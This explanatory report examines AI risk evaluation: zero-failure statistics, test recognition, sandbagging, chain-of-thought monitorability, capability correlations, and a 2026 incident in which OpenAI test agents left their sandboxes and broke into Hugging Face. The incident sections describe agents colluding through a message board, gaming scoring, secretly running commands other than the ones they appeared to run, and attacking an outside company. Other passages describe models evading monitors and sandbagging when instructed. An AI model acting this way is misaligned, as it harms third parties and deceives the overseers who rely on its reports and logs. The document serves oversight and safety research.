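A result of 0% means little without the number of runs behind it. If a model's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 3,000 runs:

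(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the bound is close to three divided by the number of runs. The table shows what the bound allows for a model that does a million runs a day.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures a day that this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
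| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true number of failures could be far below the bound, or even zero, but showing by testing alone that such a model fails at most once a day would take three million runs without a failure. A thousand badly formatted files a day may be tolerable, but even one attack a day on another company's network is too many.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and test runs usually aren't. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each. If a model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats add nothing, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. For partial correlation, a standard approximation gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

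n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is how strongly results within a scenario correlate. If r is only 0.2, the 3,000 runs provide as much information as about 440 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.7%, or 7,000 failures a day. Evaluators can't estimate r if the model passes every run, because the results don't vary. PropensityBench has a milder version of this problem, since each scenario appears six times. A model that passed all 5,874 tasks would have an upper bound of 0.05% if the tasks were independent, but 0.3% if all six versions of a scenario always had the same result.

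Repeating the same tests doesn't show how a model behaves in situations they leave out. Suppose an agent misuses an administrator's password half the time when it is stuck and can see one, and that situation arises in one real job in 2,000. At a million jobs a day, that would be 250 misuses a day. If no test scenario contains a visible password, the agent could pass three million runs and still misuse passwords at that rate. Evaluators therefore usually learn more from new kinds of scenario than from further repeats. They can also create temptations, as PropensityBench does, to make a rare failure common enough to observe.

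### When a model recognises a test

The main objection to propensity tests is that a model may recognise them and behave differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run at OpenAI.

If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at its normal rate, then:

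observed rate = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

With a true rate of 1%, evaluators would observe 0.98% if the model recognised 2% of tests, and 0.79% if it recognised 20.6%. Both errors are small compared with the other uncertainties. If the model recognised 95% of tests, however, evaluators would observe only 0.05%, a twentieth of the true rate. The rise in recognition in the experimental run matters mainly as a trend, because the error grows quickly as recognition approaches 100%.

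The error could already be larger than this formula gives. Evaluators often rely on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it knows it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The tests that are easiest to recognise may also be the ones with the most obvious temptations, where models would misbehave most often if they didn't recognise the test.

Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. A model that takes a scenario for a game with no real victims might break rules that it would keep in real work. Evaluators therefore need to know both whether a model believes it is being tested and how it acts on that belief. OpenAI's system card distinguishes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines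 what the evaluation is supposed to show. OpenAI can count only the cases in which Astra writes the reasoning down, and it revised the card to make this limit more prominent.

A model could also do badly on purpose in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it was able to sandbag without being detected. This shows that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, not that it tends to do so unprompted, but the ability alone makes a low score less reassuring.

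Sandbagging makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability. In the earlier example of a test that catches 90% of dangerous coding agents, an agent that the test didn't flag had a 0.6% chance of having the dangerous capability. If half of the capable agents sandbagged undetected, the test would catch only 45% of them, and that chance would rise to 3.1%. A high score would still be good evidence of a capability, because a model can't easily fake a skill it lacks. Sandbagging therefore matters most for models that score just below a threshold.

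### Three ways to respond

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work, as OpenAI's simulation does with Codex tasks that its staff had given to an agent. A PropensityBench scenario is easier to recognise as a test, because few real jobs involve a tool that never works and a dozen increasingly desperate messages from management. Evaluators can check a test's realism by mixing its transcripts with real ones and seeing whether a model can tell them apart. But ordinary work contains few temptations, so each one that evaluators add makes a test look less realistic.

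Another approach is to look in the model's internal activity for a pattern that distinguishes obvious tests from ordinary jobs. Researchers can then watch for this pattern in a new test, even if the model writes nothing about being tested. They can also suppress the pattern and run the test again. If misbehaviour rises from, say, 1% to 5%, the earlier result probably depended partly on the model recognising the test. However, the pattern may represent something else, such as unusual wording, and suppressing it may impair the model in other ways. This approach also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often don't have.

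Finally, developers can observe models in real use, which would eventually expose a model that behaves well only in tests. OpenAI now monitors for misalignment whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools, as it does for its own staff. The drawback is that developers see misbehaviour only after it has happened.

Real incidents can be misleading too, if developers train their models to avoid whatever the monitors catch. If an agent has ten bad habits and monitors notice eight, training might remove those eight and leave the other two, so recorded incidents would fall to zero even though the agent still had bad habits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that METR analyse a developer's internal incidents to assess whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. METR would separately assess whether the developer's internal agents could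 cause serious harm without being caught.

### How observers measure monitorability

Testing a model in realistic settings and observing it in use both depend on noticing misbehaviour. Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. Monitorability is how reliably an observer can detect misbehaviour from that reasoning and the model's actions. It determines how much anyone can learn about a model's tendencies to do harm, though it isn't such a tendency itself.

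Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measure monitorability with a score that *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the first model's chain of thought and judges whether the first model misbehaved. The score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it clears. If it catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 95% of the good ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that guesses by flipping a coin scores 0.25. One that flags everything scores zero, and so does one that flags nothing, even though flagging nothing would be right 99% of the time if only 1% of cases were bad.

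To calculate the score, researchers need cases where they know what influenced the model. For example, they can add a misleading hint to a mathematics question and see whether the answer changes. The monitor then has to tell from the reasoning whether the model relied on the hint. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* includes only tests where the added material changes the model's output at least 5% of the time, because otherwise the monitor would have little to detect. The paper tracks the score over successive steps of reinforcement learning. A developer could do the same to notice a decline before training ends.

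A low monitorability score can mean that the model's reasoning is uninformative or that the monitor is weak. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* treats monitorability as a property of the monitored model alone and checks its results with a second monitor. A developer comparing two models should at least use the same monitor for both, because a better monitor in the second test could hide a real decline in monitorability.

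*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposed a simpler method. An AI judge scores a model's reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). The method works on existing reasoning and doesn't require planted hints. Several leading models scored highly in 2025. But a model can explain a mathematics problem fully and still leave out an incriminating step when it misbehaves, so Emmons and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside tests in which a model tries to evade monitoring.

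*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rates legibility and coverage on five-point scales and combines them by taking the square root of their product. Reasoning with a legibility of 5 and a coverage of 2 scores about 3.2, below their average of 3.5, because clear writing only partly makes up for missing steps. The researchers trained a model to compress its reasoning, then trained it further to restore monitorability. If such training works for large commercial models, a developer that finds a decline in monitorability could try to reverse it. The developer would still have to check that the model had become more open about its misbehaviour as well as clearer in its explanations.

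### Longer reasoning, smaller models and Astra's decline

Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, and that a smaller model can match a larger one's performance and be easier to monitor if it reasons for longer. The longer reasoning requires more compute. For example, if a model with 500 billion parameters solves a problem in 2,000 tokens and one with 100 billion needs 20,000, the smaller model uses twice as much compute, at two operations per parameter for each token.

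Comparisons between models should allow for the length of their reasoning, since a new model might score lower on monitorability simply because it solves the same problems in fewer words. Shorter reasoning does not seem to explain Astra's result. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, with significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

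OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and is better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast, a news site, reports that the system card's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The rise is bad for monitoring, though Forkast calls it an improvement, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also leave out what a monitor is meant to detect. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

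OpenAI notes that these evasion results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It also found no sign of steganography, in which a model hides its reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A model that has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem can't easily hide it from a monitor. This protection weakens as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down.

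Astra's design raised concern for the same reason. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times, allowing more computation between written words. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about the effect on Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

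The decline also affects how to read Astra's better alignment results. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 of the simulated Codex tasks and a monitor caught 80 of them. If Astra misbehaved just as often but the monitor caught only 40, the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour. Even a real improvement could leave more misbehaviour undetected. If Astra misbehaved in only 60 tasks and the monitor caught 35 of them, it would miss 25, compared with 20 for Sol.

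These figures are invented. Astra's perfect score on the scope test is some evidence that its behaviour really did improve, since going beyond an authorised target leaves traces in its actions. OpenAI could test this further by planting known misbehaviour in records of both models' work, measuring how much of it the monitor catches, and correcting the flag counts for the difference. The correction would still be too small if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than the planted kind, which is one reason OpenAI calls for ways of auditing alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. The kind of standard Kokotajlo wants would need to require tests of the monitor at several reasoning lengths, with and without instructions to evade it, because a model could meet a single average score while its most dangerous work became unreadable. OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining would depend on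 the same measurements.

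## Monitoring a model's access, use and incidents

A developer that can't rely on a model's written reasoning can still check which systems the model can reach. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) is built on this idea. It argues that nobody yet understands which capabilities and propensities would lead to loss of control, or how much each would contribute. Access is easier to deal with, because whoever sets up an AI system can list what it can reach and reduce that access now.

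They propose managing a system's deployment context (its job and setting), its affordances (such as its tools) and its permissions, which determine how it may use those affordances. For example, a hospital might use an agent to answer patients' questions about their bills. The hospital would ask whether a fault could spread from the billing system to medical records. It would then review the agent's tools, and might find that the agent needs to look up bills but not send email. Finally, it would limit the agent's permissions to the minimum, so the agent could read bills but not change them. Staff should also expect that a more capable system might persuade them to give it more access.

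Restricting an AI system's access limits the harm it can do, whatever makes it go wrong. An agent that can only read a database, for example, can't wipe it by malice or by accident. Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to malfunction occasionally even if researchers solve alignment. Tests of the model alone also can't show how much access each customer will give it.

Economic pressure pushes companies to give AI systems more access. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get without help, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something triggers it.

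### Who holds the data after release

After release, customers decide much of a model's access, and the evidence ends up in several places.

| What to track | What it could reveal | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | An agent with more access than its job requires | The customer that set up the agent |
| Number of users and agents | How far a fault would spread | The developer, if it runs the model itself |
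| Kinds of use | People relying on the model for work that nobody tested | The developer and its customers |
| Misuse | Criminals getting past the safeguards | The developer, the victims and the police |
| Near misses | Safeguards that almost failed | Whoever stopped the incident |

If the developer has published the weights, nobody may know how many people use the model or for what. User numbers, one of the criteria in the AI Act's Annex XIII, are also a poor measure of how many agents are running, since one customer can run thousands. Rao, Keller and colleagues found that monitoring after release was still at an early stage. Scattered data are probably one reason for this.

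Developers can use logs to find failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI describes using a reasoning model to search conversations for subtle signs that the user did not get what they needed, even if the user hasn't noticed. This works less well for misuse, because someone who succeeds in misusing a model has no reason to show frustration. OpenAI also concedes that it could not prevent all misuse of its models for hacking without severely hampering defenders, so it has to detect some misuse afterwards.

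Regulators in the EU and California learn of some incidents through reporting duties, and California's duties cover loss of control, as Stix and colleagues note. OpenAI also discloses some cases voluntarily. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Outsiders can't infer from these reports how often such behaviour occurs, because the company decides which cases fit its framework.

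Incident counts also depend on the definition used. A bill by US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal defines loss of control to include a system operating beyond its intended scope, which could cover an agent that edits the wrong file. Stix and colleagues would call that a deviation, an event that causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. In their scheme, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, would probably also count as a deviation. Yet OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation.

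### How agents under test broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using 898 tasks, called ExploitGym, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to its technical report, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full capability. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and intended each one to work separately. The agents could install software through an internal package service that had internet access.

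On 8 July, agents reached the internet through this service and began using it to leave messages for one another. They later found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents. Neither company had all the relevant information. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.

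In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they got the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

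The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The researchers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of those comes from the company.

### What OpenAI had measured and what it had missed

OpenAI had measured the models' capability beforehand, and the break-in happened during another capability test. It had rated one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might already have crossed OpenAI's threshold for pausing development. A higher rating might have led to stricter precautions, but no capability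 score would have shown that agents had left their sandboxes.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The warnings came from the models' surroundings, and the company's technical report gives the details.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet during training | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
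| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the research network, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the known flaws and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of the package service's access rights | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

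The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Staff had traced the activity to the right test and identified the message board, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped much. They needed a rule for when to stop a test and a way to make sure that what one team learned reached the others.

OpenAI did not monitor the agents' written reasoning in these tests, although it did for many training runs and most internal coding. The reasoning was often explicit. For example, one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but still considered how it would help find the solution. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

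OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports another warning sign from a training run that contributed to the research model, in which agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The total rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant in that run, so a developer who tracked only the total would have missed a sharp rise in more serious messages, such as those sharing data.

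OpenAI could also have learned from old test results. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved before. Removing the unsolved tasks, or watching the agents assigned to them more closely, would have been an easy precaution.

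### Access that nobody granted

At various times the agents had internet access, contact with other agents and administrator rights, although a list of their permissions would have shown none of these.

The main difficulty for *The Loss of Control Playbook* is that the actions an affordance enables depend on the model's abilities. Stix and colleagues do tell people to consider every action that an affordance could enable. But a package service lets most models only install software, whereas a model that can find unknown flaws in the service can use it to reach the internet. Listing the possible actions therefore requires a good estimate of the model's hacking ability, which is the kind of knowledge that the Playbook is meant to work without.

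Limiting access helps even when nobody foresees the particular route a model will take. The agents all shared one package service, which gave them a way to reach one another, and OpenAI has since removed it from these research environments. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI could also reduce the models' tendency to break into systems outside the test more than a hundredfold by running them with the instructions and software from its products. This supports the Playbook's emphasis on deployment context, though OpenAI designed that experiment with the incident in mind.

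Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied too much on an assessment it made at the start of the test. In his view, developers should reassess a long-running task whenever the agent gains new capabilities, checking again which tools it can use and whether it should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

To know when to reassess, a developer has to measure the access an agent actually uses. The developer can check the agent's connections against a list of permitted destinations. It can also plant false passwords that no legitimate job needs, so any attempt to use one is strong evidence of trouble. OpenAI says it is adding "deception-based tripwires", which probably work similarly.

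### OpenAI's four layers of monitoring

On 29 October OpenAI described its expanded monitoring in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system spends little computing on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news article, describes its four layers:

- Layer 0: small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if they raise many false alarms.
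- Layer 1: an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- Layer 2: an investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to check what happened. One version looks for security emergencies, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3: for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

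Comparing records matters because agents can falsify some of them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their collection, in which an agent appeared to run one command but secretly ran another. The cases they noticed were small trials. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the logs accurately recorded false results. Network logs from outside the sandbox are harder for an agent to alter, and they don't depend on its written reasoning.

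OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity the probes clear. This sample will usually miss a single escape, but it can reveal repeated misbehaviour. If the probes miss a behaviour that an agent repeats 14 times, the sample has about a 51% chance of including at least one instance, and the chance reaches 95% at 59 instances.

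OpenAI sends reinforcement learning of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex to layer 1 without using the probes first, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart.

The system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. It also covers most work with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Both thresholds depend on capability, so OpenAI could again leave out a model that it underestimates. Including less capable models gives OpenAI some margin for error.

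### A replay and a real escape

To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes such an alert would have given its staff time to stop the agents.

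In OpenAI's own timeline, agents reached the public internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted internal data from Hugging Face. In the replay, "first left" probably refers to 9 July, when other agents broke out of their sandboxes by a different route. If so, the alert came almost two days after agents first reached the internet, though still well before the break-in.

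The replay also tested the monitors on records that OpenAI had already studied closely, and OpenAI had used what it learned to make the monitors better at recognising the same behaviour. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of the result. A replay of one incident doesn't show how often the monitors raise false alarms, or whether they would catch agents that behaved differently.

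The replay also can't show how staff would have responded. In June they received an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule may matter more than faster detection, because the June alert came much earlier than the one in the replay.

In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

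| | July replay | September escape |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI know of the escape beforehand? | Yes | No |
| Time to alert | About 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| What staff did | Not part of the test | Began a review three minutes later and paused training |

The September case is better evidence because the monitors caught an escape that OpenAI did not yet know about, and staff acted on the alert. But we can't tell much from a single success about how many escapes the system would miss. Monitors that catch only one escape in 20 would have a 5% chance of catching the first one. If the monitors in this case missed other escapes, outsiders would probably not hear about them.

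In both cases the alert came after the escape. The July attack took days, so there would have been time to act, but some steps were much faster. On 11 July, agents shared credentials from Hugging Face's systems 26 minutes after they first extracted internal data. Under OpenAI's targets, up to 30 minutes could pass before a check, another 30 before an alert and 30 more before staff had to decide, or 90 minutes in all.

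Preventing faster harms requires a check before the agent acts. OpenAI offers one in Codex, where a second model reviews actions that need special permissions and can block them. This reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions when OpenAI ran it on records from the Hugging Face incident.

### The cost of monitoring

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the compute needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute used to run the models. The company did not say how much of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If it monitored 40% of the total, monitoring would add about 8% to its overall computing needs.

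OpenAI says the cost of monitoring varies substantially between kinds of work, and the layers probably explain part of this. If the probes flagged 10% of activity, layer 1 would read that and a random 5% of the rest, or 14.5% of everything. If the reviewer used as much computing as the activity it read, it would add about 15% to the cost, compared with 100% if it read everything. Work that skips the probes would cost more to monitor unless the reviewer was a much smaller model.

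Pauses also delay training. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer and for another 11 days in September. Earlier detection might have avoided the first pause, but a working alert led to the second, so monitoring won't necessarily make up for its overhead by preventing delays. OpenAI says that every developer should monitor its most capable models. But if monitoring adds 20% to the compute a developer needs, a competitor that skipped it could do a fifth more work with the same chips.

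## Whether general ability predicts specific dangers

Testing every new model for every danger is expensive. If general ability closely predicts dangerous capabilities, a developer could track one measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or pretraining loss, and test for specific dangers only occasionally. If it doesn't, each danger needs its own tests.

### How closely benchmark scores move together

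Researchers usually study this by collecting many models' scores on many benchmarks and looking for factors, which are hidden quantities that would explain why groups of scores rise and fall together. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues reduced benchmark scores to a few factors and used them to predict how models would do on other tasks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that the main factor found this way is largely a proxy for model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so scores can rise and fall together even if the tasks have little else in common.

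In more recent data, Epoch AI also found strong agreement between benchmarks, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics benchmark.

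In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79% for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, so their results are not independent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a share of about half, using a set of benchmarks that also covers video and computer use.

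The same analysis found a weaker second factor, which combines good scores on agentic tasks with poor scores on vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one factor dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on all tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. The second factor is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

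If general ability and hacking skill rise together only because developers improve both, general ability would stop predicting hacking skill once developers stopped doing so. For example, a developer could train a model to hack without changing its general score much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber suggests that this kind of specialisation is realistic.

### What a correlation allows

Epoch AI found that its general index had a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, although the lowest was 0.46. The index is calculated from the same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates these correlations.

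Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a lot of room. The general score then explains 0.9², or 81%, of the variation in the specific skill. The typical size of what remains is

√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of models fall within 1.96 times that distance, or about 0.85 standard deviations, of the prediction. A model of exactly average general ability could therefore be anywhere from about the 20th to the 80th percentile in hacking.

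Real predictions are about this accurate. Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks of paid professional work or tool use, each from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, which leaves a 95% range of about 0.93 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. Replacing the average with three factors, which keep more detail about a model's other abilities, helped only slightly, explaining 81% and narrowing the range to 0.85. This gain disappeared with some statistical methods, though these also predicted less accurately overall.

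The next table shows how this affects a safety decision. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its hacking skill is one standard deviation above average.

| Model's general ability | Chance that it is dangerous if r = 0.9 | Chance that it is dangerous if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1% | 8% |
| 0.5 above average | 10% | 18% |
| 1 above average | 41% | 34% |
| 1.5 above average | 79% | 53% |
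| 2 above average | 97% | 71% |

If the general score has a correlation of 0.9 with a dangerous capability, it is a good guide for models far from the danger threshold but of little use for those near it. If the correlation is 0.7, evaluators cannot use the score to rule out the danger with much confidence, even for an average model.

A regulator who compares the latest models will usually find a weaker correlation than the published ones, which come from pools that mix old, weak models with new, strong ones. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time rank similarly on almost any benchmark. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half the variation in the main factor. Suppose general ability and hacking skill have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, but general ability varies only 30% as much among this year's leading models. If the prediction errors stay the same size,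 the correlation within that group is about 0.53, and general ability explains 28% of the variation in hacking skill.

The general score is also subject to error. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.1 on its index, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. That interval spans about five months of improvement at the recent rate.

### Safety benchmarks are a different case

Epoch's categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, so its correlations do not show how well general ability predicts dangerous capabilities. Researchers have looked more closely at safety benchmarks, many of which test how a model behaves.

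Ren and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Grey and Segerie list this practice, called "safetywashing", among the problems of evaluation.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found much less agreement among benchmarks for AI agents. It compared 18 models on three benchmarks, which measure whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, how often attacks on it succeed, and whether a model recognises that a harmless record of an agent's actions is harmless. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, and the analysis found no common factor.

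The same paper shows that small samples can mislead. With seven models, the correlation between two of the benchmarks was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, it was 0.02. A 95% interval for the first figure would have run from about −0.94 to 0.22, so the evidence for a trade-off was already weak.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different benchmarks. The 2026 result also has little bearing on dangerous skills. General ability may be a fair guide to a model's ability to break into a network but a poor guide to its tendency to do so. PropensityBench's weak correlation between general ability and misbehaviour is consistent with this but too uncertain to confirm it.

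### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A general measure is also less useful if dangerous abilities appear without warning. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues traced many of these jumps to how researchers had scored the tests.

Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it succeeds with probability p^10.

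| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The values in the left column could rise steadily from one model to the next while those in the right column stayed near zero and then rose sharply. A researcher who counted correct answers would then see a sudden new ability, even though counting correct tokens would show gradual improvement.

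This explains many jumps but doesn't make them harmless, because a thief who needs every step of an attack to work cares about the right column. Monitors can apply Schaeffer and colleagues' argument to get earlier warning by scoring partial progress, as AISI did in its simulated network attack.

Later work suggests that some thresholds are not just a result of how tasks are scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on 12 datasets and found that pretraining loss predicted their performance regardless of their size. But on some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain value, which was the same for all of those tasks.

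This result supports using pretraining loss as a measure, since a small model trained for longer and a large one trained for less time should gain an ability at the same loss. But researchers can't know the threshold for a task until at least one model has passed it. OpenAI, for example, could match new abilities to levels of loss only after its models had gained them.

Predicting the exact score on a task is harder still. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, found that the standard formulas for loss could not accurately model performance on individual tasks, so they predicted it in two steps, starting from model size and the amount of training data. Such methods work best for tasks with plenty of results from smaller models, and they have nothing to extrapolate from if all the smaller models score zero on a dangerous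 skill.

### Hacking and general ability in 2026

Events in 2026 allow a rough comparison between one danger, hacking, and a general measure of ability. AISI measures a time horizon for hacking much as METR does for software, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

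The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year under the estimate that it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold under the estimate that it doubles every 4.7 months.

GPT-5.5 was well above the trend in hacking but close to the trend in general ability. Extending Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score in September 2024 gives about 159 for late April 2026. GPT-5.5 came out that month and scored 158.7, and its more powerful Pro version scored 161.7.

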